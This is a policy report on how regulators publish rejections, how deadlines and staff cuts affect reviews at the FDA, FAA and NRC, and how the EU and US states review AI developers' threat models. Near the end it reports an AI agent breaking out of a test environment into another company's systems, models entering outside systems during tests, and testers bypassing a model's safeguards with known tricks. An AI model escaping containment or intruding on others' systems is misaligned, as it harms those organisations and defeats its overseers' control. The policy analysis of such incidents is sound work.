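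Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) points out that the EMA, Europe's drug regulator, has to publish its reasons for refusing a drug. If a company withdraws its application, European law also requires the EMA to publish any assessment it has made. Without this rule, companies could avoid publicity by withdrawing just before a refusal. *New drug submissions in Canada* reports that companies withdrew 14 submissions for new drugs there between December 2015 and the end of 2022. In 11 cases the Canadian regulator had already found deficiencies that would have prevented approval, but it generally published few details or none.

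| | After an approval | After a refusal or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | The application, questions, answers and evaluation, with secrets removed | Much the same, including any letter of denial |
| FAA | The certificate and any special conditions, but little of the analysis | Usually nothing |
| FDA | Its reviews and often earlier rejection letters, with secrets removed | Usually nothing until 2025; many letters since then, with interruptions |
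| EMA | Its assessment report | Its assessment and reasons, with secrets removed |

### The 737 MAX documents

In October 2019 FlyersRights, a passengers' group, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FAA for records of the changes Boeing was making to the grounded 737 MAX. The FAA found 49,000 pages, and the group narrowed its request to the documents the agency would rely on in deciding whether the aircraft could fly again. The first court to hear the case said the FAA eventually listed 108 of these documents (Kollar-Kotelly, 2021, *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration*). The FAA withheld 37 completely, removed business information from another 38, and released only five with no deletions.

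The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold a company's confidential commercial information. Under a 2019 Supreme Court decision, confidentiality depends largely on whether the company normally keeps the information private. A manufacturer that has always kept its hazard analyses secret therefore has a good chance of keeping them secret, even after two of its aircraft have crashed.

FlyersRights argued that Boeing could not have expected secrecy this time, because the head of the FAA had promised transparency and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". The appeals court found these promises too general to support the argument. The group also argued that Boeing's methods of showing compliance had become a kind of secret law once the FAA accepted them. The court disagreed, because Boeing had developed the methods for the 737 MAX and no regulation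 obliged the FAA to accept them for any other aircraft.

The FAA had also withheld comments by its own staff. It kept two documents containing these comments, 79 pages of charts in all, entirely secret because the comments would have revealed Boeing's data and methods. A Boeing paralegal told the court that even a table of contents could be a "roadmap" to how the company obtains certification. In June 2023 the appeals court ruled for the FAA on every point.

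The judges were deciding what the law allowed and did not consider whether secrecy made the aircraft safer. The FAA had published a summary of its review in November 2020, when it let the 737 MAX fly again. Outsiders could read the FAA's conclusions but couldn't check them against most of Boeing's evidence. Six aviation safety experts supported the group's appeal.

### What companies left out of their press releases

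Researchers at the FDA could read the agency's confidential rejection letters, so they could measure how much the secrecy hid. In a June 2015 study in the medical journal BMJ, Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of these "complete response letters", sent between August 2008 and June 2013, with the companies' press releases. They listed the FDA's reasons in each letter and looked for matching statements in the company's announcement. *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015) gives the sample as 48 applications for conventional drugs and 13 for biological products.

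An FDA study compared the agency's complete response letters, which explain why it did not approve a drug, with the companies' press releases. The press releases matched 93 of the 687 reasons in the letters, or 14%, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by an advocate of publication. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reported that companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and that about a fifth of the press releases matched none of the reasons.

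The 14% figure probably makes companies look more secretive than they were. Press releases are short, and the figure counts a small manufacturing fault the same as a deadly side effect. The FDA had also referred 35 of the 61 applications to an advisory committee, according to Pink Sheet (2015), so investors could often have heard its doubts at a public meeting.

The serious omissions are harder to excuse. The FDA says companies failed to mention about 40% of its requests for a new clinical trial of safety or efficacy. AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge* reports that seven FDA letters cited high death rates among trial participants, but only one press release mentioned the deaths.

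Companies disclosed even less when the FDA found an application too incomplete to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) covers 103 such letters from 2008 to 2017. Companies announced only 16 of them and mentioned 5% of the FDA's reasons. Companies with shares traded in the United States announced 14 of their 42 letters, while private companies announced one of 35. This is probably because listed companies have legal duties to their investors. A regulator can't rely on those duties to make private companies disclose bad news.

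### The FDA starts publishing, and stops

On 10 July 2025, the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters in a public database. All of them concerned drugs it had since approved, and it had already published most of them elsewhere (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). On 4 September, the FDA went further by releasing 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promising to publish new letters promptly.

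The published letters name the company. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) found that in the September batch, the FDA left its criticism of trials and statistics largely readable but blacked out most of the problems with product quality. This mostly makes sense, because a rival could copy a formula or a production process, while patients and doctors have more use for the results of a failed trial.

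The database had more than 300 letters by April 2026, when a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of a drug company it did not name. According to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*, the petition called the releases "unlawful" and asked the FDA to stop them. It also asked for a procedure giving companies ten days to object before publication.

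The FDA stopped posting letters that month. In July the government confirmed the pause, and within days the agency posted 14 more letters (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*). In October it put the letters first in its plan for greater openness (FDA, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger*, 2026). On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the agency seemed to have stopped posting them again.

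The petitioner has a reasonable legal argument. Some of the published letters concerned applications that companies had never announced, and an FDA regulation bars the agency from revealing such applications. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, called publishing certain letters "just not legal", according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*. The FDA plans to change the regulation and has asked Congress for explicit authority to release what the letters say. Either change would give the policy a firmer legal basis, although a new rule might not settle how much of each letter the agency may publish.

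### Does publication help?

The case for publication is strongest where it lets people check what companies say about a rejection. Lurie and colleagues showed that companies often left out things patients and investors would want to know, and a company is less likely to do this if anyone can read the letter. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reported that Ritu Baral, an investment analyst, thinks companies now disclose more, but that she had seen no formal study of the effect. Disc Medicine published its own letter when it announced a rejection in February 2026. Researchers could now repeat the BMJ comparison with letters from before and after the change, without needing access to secret files.

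The FDA's account of a dispute may also be wrong. When the agency published its letter to Capricor about the company's muscular dystrophy treatment, Capricor accused the FDA of misinterpreting the data. Because the letter was public, other scientists could at least compare the two accounts.

The FDA also says that companies repeat each other's mistakes because they can't read each other's rejections. This is plausible for small companies and for new kinds of treatment. But in 26% of the refuse-to-file letters that Chahal and colleagues studied, the FDA noted that the company had not followed advice it had already received about its own drug. Those companies probably wouldn't learn much from letters about other companies' drugs.

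Publication may also teach companies to write more convincing applications without making their products safer. The consultant Steven Grossman told BioSpace that companies will write their submissions differently once they know the FDA's letters will become public. Their submissions might then contain better evidence or just more careful wording, and a reviewer would need the underlying data to tell which.

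Some supporters of openness hope it will expose weak reviews. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* argues that companies' submissions can show the public whether an agency is doing its job, and gives the 737 MAX documents as an example. Rejection letters do little to expose weak reviews, because the FDA sends them when its reviewers have found a fault. In the case of the 737 MAX, the FAA had accepted Boeing's mistaken assumption that pilots would correct a failure of the flight-control system within a few seconds. To find such errors, outsiders need the analyses behind approvals and the regulator's reasons for accepting them.

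Outsiders can sometimes catch problems that a regulator's reviewers missed. Independent researchers, for example, found harm in the muraglitazar data that an FDA committee had missed. But publication only helps if the agency has written down its reasons. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's written assessment came a year late, so outsiders had no explanation to challenge at the time.

### The objections

The petition against the FDA says that one letter, to Immedica Pharma, gave competitors a "roadmap" to approval. The FDA means something close to this when it says companies should learn from each other's failures. The information is valuable to both rivals and the public because it shows what evidence the product still needs. Immedica has some cause for complaint, since it paid for the attempt and its competitors didn't. If this happened often, companies might spend less on being the first to try something.

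For safety problems, however, the public gains if a rival can avoid a hazard without rediscovering it. Companies seem able to tolerate the loss, since they keep applying to the European Medicines Agency even though it publishes its refusals. This is only weak evidence that publication does no harm, because few large drug companies could afford to give up the European market.

Another worry is that publication will make companies say less to regulators. Eva Temkin, a former FDA lawyer, argued that prompt release could hinder discussion between the agency and sponsors, according to RAPS's *Expert*. The NRC had a similar dispute over safety reports that a nuclear industry body gave it voluntarily on condition that it keep them secret. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the appeals court in Washington let the NRC withhold the reports. The industry body could have stopped sharing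 them if the NRC had published them.

An applicant must hand over the required evidence or go without approval, so publication is more likely to discourage early conversations and voluntary reports than to discourage formal submissions. The FDA still keeps the minutes of its meetings with companies private, which leaves some room for frank discussion. Publication may also make the FDA less frank. Grossman expects it to write its letters differently, and if they became vaguer, companies would find it harder to fix the problems.

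Security is a good reason to withhold some details. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC took its website offline and screened material before putting it back. The concern is greater for AI threat models, because a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a pathogen might help a reader make one. But a regulator could disclose that a developer had never tested its filters against repeated attempts to get past them, and still leave out the details of any attempt that worked.

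Removing secrets also takes a lot of work. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, considered publishing the letters and later said that a shortage of staff, not objections from industry, had stopped him. Jungman said that the agency had later discussed letting companies review the deletions and ask for changes, but lacked the people to do it. Officials also worried that an employee who released a secret by mistake could face criminal charges. In 2025 the FDA published letters without consulting companies first, which saved work but became one of the petition's main complaints.

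### Publishing only part of a review

The NRC avoids much of this work by having the company prepare the public version. The company knows which details are secret, so the agency only has to check whether the company has removed too much. Companies tend to remove more than they need to, so the NRC has to be willing to reject excessive redactions. The FDA could do the same by asking the sponsor to mark the secrets in a rejection letter within the ten days that the petition requests. It would then publish the letter on time whether or not the sponsor replied.

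Redacting company secrets works badly when a document mixes the regulator's criticism with the company's data. An FAA official told the court that redacting the 737 MAX documents further would have left only meaningless sentence fragments. But the judges noted that an agency can sometimes release its own analysis without revealing the company's information. This would be easier if reviewers wrote a separate public account from the start.

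A regulator's published account of a review could leave out drawings, computer code, manufacturing methods and the details of an attack. It would still need to give the hazard, the assumption the reviewers doubted, the evidence they asked for, and their reason for accepting or rejecting the company's answer. For the 737 MAX, the FAA could have disclosed that Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots correcting an unexpected nose-down movement within a few seconds. Competitors would have learned very little about how to build an aircraft, and airline pilots could have told the FAA whether they thought the assumption was realistic.

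## Do deadlines and staff shortages change what reviewers catch?

A reviewer who runs short of time may accept an assumption she would otherwise question. Researchers would find it hard to measure how often this happens at the NRC and the FAA, which approve few new designs. The FDA approves dozens of new drugs a year and has a deadline for each, so researchers can compare the drugs it approved just before the deadline with the rest.

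### Fees and deadlines at the FDA

From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it rejected. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which lets the agency charge drug companies fees to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines. The original limit for a standard drug was 12 months, shortened to ten after 1997 (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). A "priority" drug, one expected to offer a significant improvement, gets six months. The FDA aims to decide nine in ten applications on time, and it can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug.

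The deadlines matter to the FDA because its budget depends partly on meeting them. In 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs, and missing the targets could have cost it tens of millions of dollars for staff. But the fees also paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so a comparison of drugs approved before and after 1992 would mix the effects of hurrying and extra staff.

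### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn avoided this problem by comparing drugs that all had deadlines. In a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, they compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it had approved earlier or later. Of the drugs approved in those two months, 14% had left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

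The FDA said its records didn't match those of Carpenter's team. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, denied that deadlines affected safety and said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too, and he put his data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 last-minute drugs and 5% of 226 others, or about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. The correction cut the ratio between the two rates from nearly 5 to 3, and with so few cases, moving a handful of drugs between the groups would change it again.

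The 2012 study, which covers 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, is larger and has stronger evidence on timing. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still waiting for a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before there were deadlines, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. When the limit for standard drugs fell from 12 months to ten, approvals in the tenth month rose sharply. So deadlines clearly change when the FDA approves drugs.

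The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high for last-minute approvals, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. They suspect that the FDA and the company rush the last stage of a review, when the two settle the label and the plans for managing risks. This would fit the results, since reviewers could perhaps have put some of the later warnings on the first label.

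### Hurried reviewers or difficult drugs?

The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study contains errors and leaves out obvious differences between the drugs. In their corrected data, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. They have a stake in the answer but know the agency's records well.

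The objection about differences between drugs is serious. Suppose reviewers finish the easy drugs early and need all the available time for the difficult ones. Decisions on the difficult drugs would then cluster near the deadline, and those drugs would cause more trouble later even if nobody had hurried.

Another team found a smaller effect. In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (katheride reproduces the abstract in *Hot Topics*, a college library's blog). Drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, with a plausible range of 1.19 to 3.05. But drugs approved in under 200 days had less than half the rate of other drugs. This counts against the simple view that fast reviews are dangerous, and suggests that drugs that are easy to review do tend to get through quickly.

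FDA researchers also doubt that more time would have helped. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, conclude that reviewers apparently could not have foreseen most later problems from the data they had. This is true of some drugs, such as Vioxx, for which the FDA lacked a large enough trial and another month of review would not have produced one. But the researchers mostly tested facts that are easy to count, and a reviewer with more time might notice something harder to measure.

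The FDA could largely settle whether deadlines change what reviewers catch by giving a random selection of reviews two extra months, then comparing those drugs' labels and later safety records with those of drugs reviewed on the normal schedule.

### The December rush

Regulators also hurry when no law requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 15% of American drug approvals between 1980 and 2016 came in December, nearly twice the average for other months. In a group of European and Asian countries, December's share was 21%. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in Asia. The researchers think officials were trying to finish pending work by these dates.

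Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including deaths. This is better evidence of hurried work than the deadline studies provide, because there is no obvious reason why difficult drugs would be approved more often in December, and by the researchers' measures December's drugs were no more novel than others. But counting reported side effects is a crude measure, since there are more reports about widely used drugs. The researchers estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, which they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

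According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, the FDA replied that almost 40% of its approvals came in December from the 1980s until 1992, and that it has spread them more evenly since then. If so, the formal deadlines reduced the December rush but created a new rush to meet them. Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring agencies to spread approvals over the year, or holding back some drugs approved in busy periods for a second review.

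### Too few specialists at the FAA

Nobody has comparable figures for aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the 737 MAX, but its members did not have to agree on each finding, so this one may have been a minority view. Insurance Journal reported that only 24 of the 45 FAA staff who oversaw Boeing's unit were engineers, or about one engineer for every 60 people in the unit.

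A shortage of specialists probably made the FAA more likely to miss the danger of MCAS, the system that pushed the aircraft's nose down. But Boeing had also left information out of some manuals, so the FAA pilots who assessed training needs didn't fully understand the system. More staff would have helped only if they had examined MCAS themselves. So a rise in the FAA's total headcount wouldn't show that it had fixed the problem. The number of its engineers who can assess flight-control software without Boeing's help would be a more useful figure.

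### The 18-month limit on reactor reviews

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping the fees it can collect. If a review takes too long, the NRC presumably has to pay for the rest of it some other way.

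The FDA's experience suggests that a deadline backed by money will change when the NRC makes its decisions, but it doesn't show what the NRC's reviewers will miss. A reactor review involves more back-and-forth over an unfinished analysis than a drug review does, and the NRC took 22 months to refuse Oklo's application. Under an 18-month deadline, the NRC could refuse a weak application sooner, or it could approve the design and leave the hard questions for later, as it did with NuScale's steam generators.

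The NRC recently finished reviewing TerraPower's application to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months instead of the planned 27. POWER reported that Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, credits disciplined management and clear communication. In January 2026 she expected two more reviews to take 17 and 18.5 months. She considers these results evidence that the NRC can work faster under its existing rules.

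That is encouraging, but TerraPower was applying for a construction permit, so the NRC had only a preliminary safety analysis to review. Finishing in 18 months is good evidence that the agency had been allowing more time than it needed, though it is weak evidence that the staff caught every problem. A better test would be to count the questions that the staff's safety evaluation leaves for the operating licence stage and compare that number with the counts from slower reviews.

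### Reusing the government's test data

Trump also ordered the NRC to speed up approval of designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested. The NRC's review should "focus solely" on risks from new uses of the reactor and not revisit risks that the other department has addressed, according to the order as the NRC quotes it in the Federal Register (2026). The NRC's October 2026 rule on reusing test data puts this policy into effect.

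Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), two groups opposed to nuclear power, and several allies argued in their comments on the draft rule that it would change the safety standard for these reactors. Other critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, pointed out that some of the data might be classified and that the departments accept different levels of risk. FedScoop reported that the NRC received nearly 140 separate comments. The NRC promised that its reviews would stay independent and added a passage to the rule confirming that applicants must still meet all of its requirements.

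Much depends on whether the NRC reuses measurements or conclusions about safety. A measurement of how hot a fuel rod became is equally useful whoever took it, and NRC reviewers have always relied on experiments done by others. A finding that the reactor was safe enough may not carry over, because the Energy Department may have reached it for a small prototype that ran briefly at a remote site. The rule allows reviewers to question such a finding, but the order discourages them from doing so, and a deadline gives them another reason not to.

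### Shorter hearings

The NRC has also shortened the hearings in which outsiders can challenge a licence. It published new rules on 3 November 2026 for cases it announces from 3 December. The NRC expects most hearings to finish within about 11 to 13.5 months, and the simplest in under six months (National Law Review, 2026). Challengers must name the legal requirement behind each objection, and anyone who raises a new issue after a set date must meet the stricter test for reopening the record. NRC staff no longer have to compile a hearing file for the parties.

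The NRC dropped some harsher proposals that would have limited representation by people who aren't lawyers and made challengers argue their whole case before learning whether they would get a hearing. It also left unchanged the rules on who may bring a challenge.

Most challenges probably don't uncover a safety problem, and a long hearing can delay a sound plant. But the hearings of 1972 and 1973, which took more than a year, brought out government experts' doubts about emergency cooling. Under the new rules, outsiders who suspect a safety problem will have less time to find the people and documents that could confirm it.

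### Losing experienced reviewers

The NRC has to meet these deadlines with fewer people. Trump told it to cut staff as it reorganised, according to a government summary of *Executive Order 14300*, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would remove nearly 200 more full-time posts. People are also leaving faster than usual. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows.

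In early 2026 the NRC's remaining staff were also writing more than two dozen rules to carry out the order, and the engineers who understand reactors well enough to write them are often the ones the agency needs for reviews.

This could plausibly make the NRC miss more. Experienced experts spotted the boron problem in NuScale's reactor, and a newcomer following the Standard Review Plan might not have. But nobody has measured the effect, or can yet count what the NRC missed in its new fast reviews, because none of those reactors is running. In the meantime, the NRC could publish how many confirmatory calculations its staff run for each application and how many years of experience the reviewers have. If both fell as reviews got shorter, the claim that independent review is unchanged would be hard to believe.

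### The cost of waiting

Slow reviews also cause deaths by delaying useful drugs. If a new drug would save 1,200 lives a year, every two months of extra review leads to 200 deaths. The delay is worth it only if reviewers use the time to prevent at least as many deaths, by finding flaws in this drug or others. Regulators may give too little weight to deaths from delay, because the families of people harmed by a drug know whom to blame, while the families of people who died waiting for a drug may never learn that it could have helped.

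Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they counted only the harm from rushed approvals, and that rushing could do more good than harm if regulators are generally too cautious. Even then, it would make no sense to loosen the standard only for drugs that happen to come up for approval in December.

Some delay may also add no safety. In *An FDA Report Card*, Tabarrok found wide differences in performance among 12 of the FDA's drug review divisions. Some divisions may have drugs that are harder to review, but if a slow division catches no more problems than a fast one, the FDA could speed it up at little risk.

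Trump's argument about reactors is that the country stopped building them. The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) notes that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Far fewer have followed. If a utility burns coal because it can't get a reactor approved, people breathe the smoke. But the NRC is only one cause of the decline, along with high construction costs and slower growth in demand for electricity. NuScale, for example, has had a certified design since 2023 but still has no plant running.

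The NRC can save time without checking less if it rejects incomplete applications sooner. If it had rejected Oklo's earlier, Oklo would have known sooner that its application was incomplete, and the reviewers could have worked on other applications.

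## What review do governments now give AI developers' threat models?

AI developers do not need approval from any American, British or European agency before releasing a new model. They still write threat models because their own safety policies or a law calls for them. Officials may see the full analysis, a summary or nothing.

A reactor company has to submit its hazard analysis to the NRC, which judges it by published criteria, can examine the evidence behind it, can refuse the licence, and publishes its findings. The table shows which of these five features the arrangements for AI had in late 2026.

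| | Duty to submit the analysis | Published criteria | Access to the evidence | Power to refuse or restrict | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, by the time of release | For the method, but developers set the acceptable risk | Yes, including the model itself | No approval step, but can restrict or recall a model | No duty |
| California, SB 53 | Summaries only | A list of topics to cover | No right in the Act | Fines only | Yearly anonymised incident figures |
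| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Summaries only | A list of topics, and the state may add rules | No right in the Act | Fines only | Yearly anonymised incident figures |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Summaries only | A list of topics to cover | For a private auditor | Fines only | The audit report, with redactions |
| California, SB 813 | None | For choosing auditors, due by 2028 | By agreement | None | Auditors report their methods |
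| UK and US testing institutes | None | None that bind developers | To the model, by agreement | None | Sometimes |
| White House accord | No legal duty | None in law | By agreement | None | No legal duty |

The European Union is the only place where a public agency receives the threat model itself and has the power to act on it. California, New York and Illinois mainly make sure that a company publishes a safety policy and follows it. The British and American institutes test the AI model, so they may find that it can help with a cyberattack without checking whether the developer is right about who would launch one.

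### What developers send the AI Office

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and puts extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers.

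The Act gives little detail on how to show all this. The detail is in a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

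Signatories send their general safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The model report is AI law's closest equivalent to a reactor's safety analysis report. The developer must explain in it which risks it identified and how it analysed them, justify accepting the remaining risk, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

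The developer also has to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Like the FDA's patient files, these let a reviewer see what the model did as well as how it scored. But if a model does something dangerous in one test run out of 100, five random samples will miss it about 95% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples and probably should.

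The code is weaker on criteria. Every signatory must consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. The code also sets standards for careful testing, but it lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A reviewer therefore has no equivalent of the 2,200°F limit on a reactor's fuel cladding. The NRC's new Part 53 also lets applicants propose their own targets, but the NRC has to agree to them before the reactor runs.

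An AI developer does not have to submit its model report until the model goes on the market, and in some cases it can send the full version up to 15 working days later. Most of the AI Office's review will therefore happen while people are already using the model. At Davis-Besse, the NRC found it hardest to act on its doubts while the reactor was already running.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and, if they aren't enough, conduct its own evaluation of the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Act allows it to appoint outside experts for the evaluation and to request access to the source code. Such an evaluation is the AI version of a confirmatory analysis, and it could be a strong one because the AI Office can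 run its own tests instead of repeating the developer's.

If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A Commission spokesman said in September that it would do this "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million.

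The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq reports that the safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Accounts differ on how many companies had to answer them. Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing more than 30 firms' replies about safety, while Mondaq says the requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright and training data.

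The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may matter as much as the formal requests if a developer leaves a bad test result out of its model report.

It is less clear whether the Act covers accidents that happen before a release. In July an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported three cases in which its own models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The Commission asked both companies for details. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some experts think the Act doesn't apply here, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official disagreed and said the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

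If the experts are right, the AI Office has little power over the part of a threat model that covers the developer's own tests. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that she also said a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. That is sensible advice, but a developer that expected officials to act on it would have a reason to write a more reassuring threat model.

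### California and New York

California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its main duties on developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they decide that a model is dangerous and what they do about it. By the time they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped make a weapon, committed a serious crime without supervision or escaped control.

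The developer can keep the assessment in its own files. About every three months, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. This covers some of what the EU may have left out. But the Act doesn't require the office to judge the summary or give it the right to see the tests.

A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, which gives it a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises to attack its own filters 1,000 times before each release but does so only 900 times, while another promises "appropriate testing" and attacks its filters ten times. The first company has broken the law, but the second may well not have, even though it has much weaker evidence for its threat model.

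Another part of SB 53 comes closer to a review of the threat model. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. California's attorney general could therefore sue a developer whose summary unreasonably understated the risk. A court would then have to consider whether the underlying analysis was sound, but probably long after the model's release.

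In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Somebody would have had to judge whether a risk was unreasonable. Governor Hochul objected that the bill wasn't specific enough, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

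The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not include the ban. From 1 January 2027, when the bill takes effect, a large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate a model in the state. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not hazards. Fines can reach $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

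A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, such as one requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Developers fund the office, so it may be able to afford specialists to read the frameworks.

### Auditors in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

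Neither the developer nor the auditor is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. An auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient, much as a member of Boeing's unit had to think about the next pay rise.

The bigger limit is that the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer has overlooked a hazard. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. If the café's deep fryer came under such a law, the auditor would check whether the maker had tested the cut-out as often as its policy required, but wouldn't have to ask whether the maker had forgotten that hot oil can boil over. A good auditor might raise that hazard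 anyway, but an audit that missed it would still satisfy the Act.

Within 30 days of getting the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state. The private auditor therefore sees more than the government does. Outsiders will be able to read the auditor's findings on whether a company kept its promises, which neither California nor New York provides for. Neither the auditor nor the state can block a release on the grounds that the threat model is weak.

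### Voluntary reviews and tests

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, could eventually lead to deeper reviews than the Illinois audits. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and in choosing methods for doing so. Such an organisation could question the threat model itself.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require developers to hire an auditor. Their main incentive to do so is that in a lawsuit over harm from a model, a court can treat an audit done to California's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. CIO Dive reported that California also passed a bill to create a register of AI auditors. A draft federal bill would license verification organisations and require large developers to use them, according to DLA Piper (2026).

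The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with developers, sometimes before release. In November 2024, the British institute and CAISI's predecessor published results from joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers used publicly known tricks to get past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

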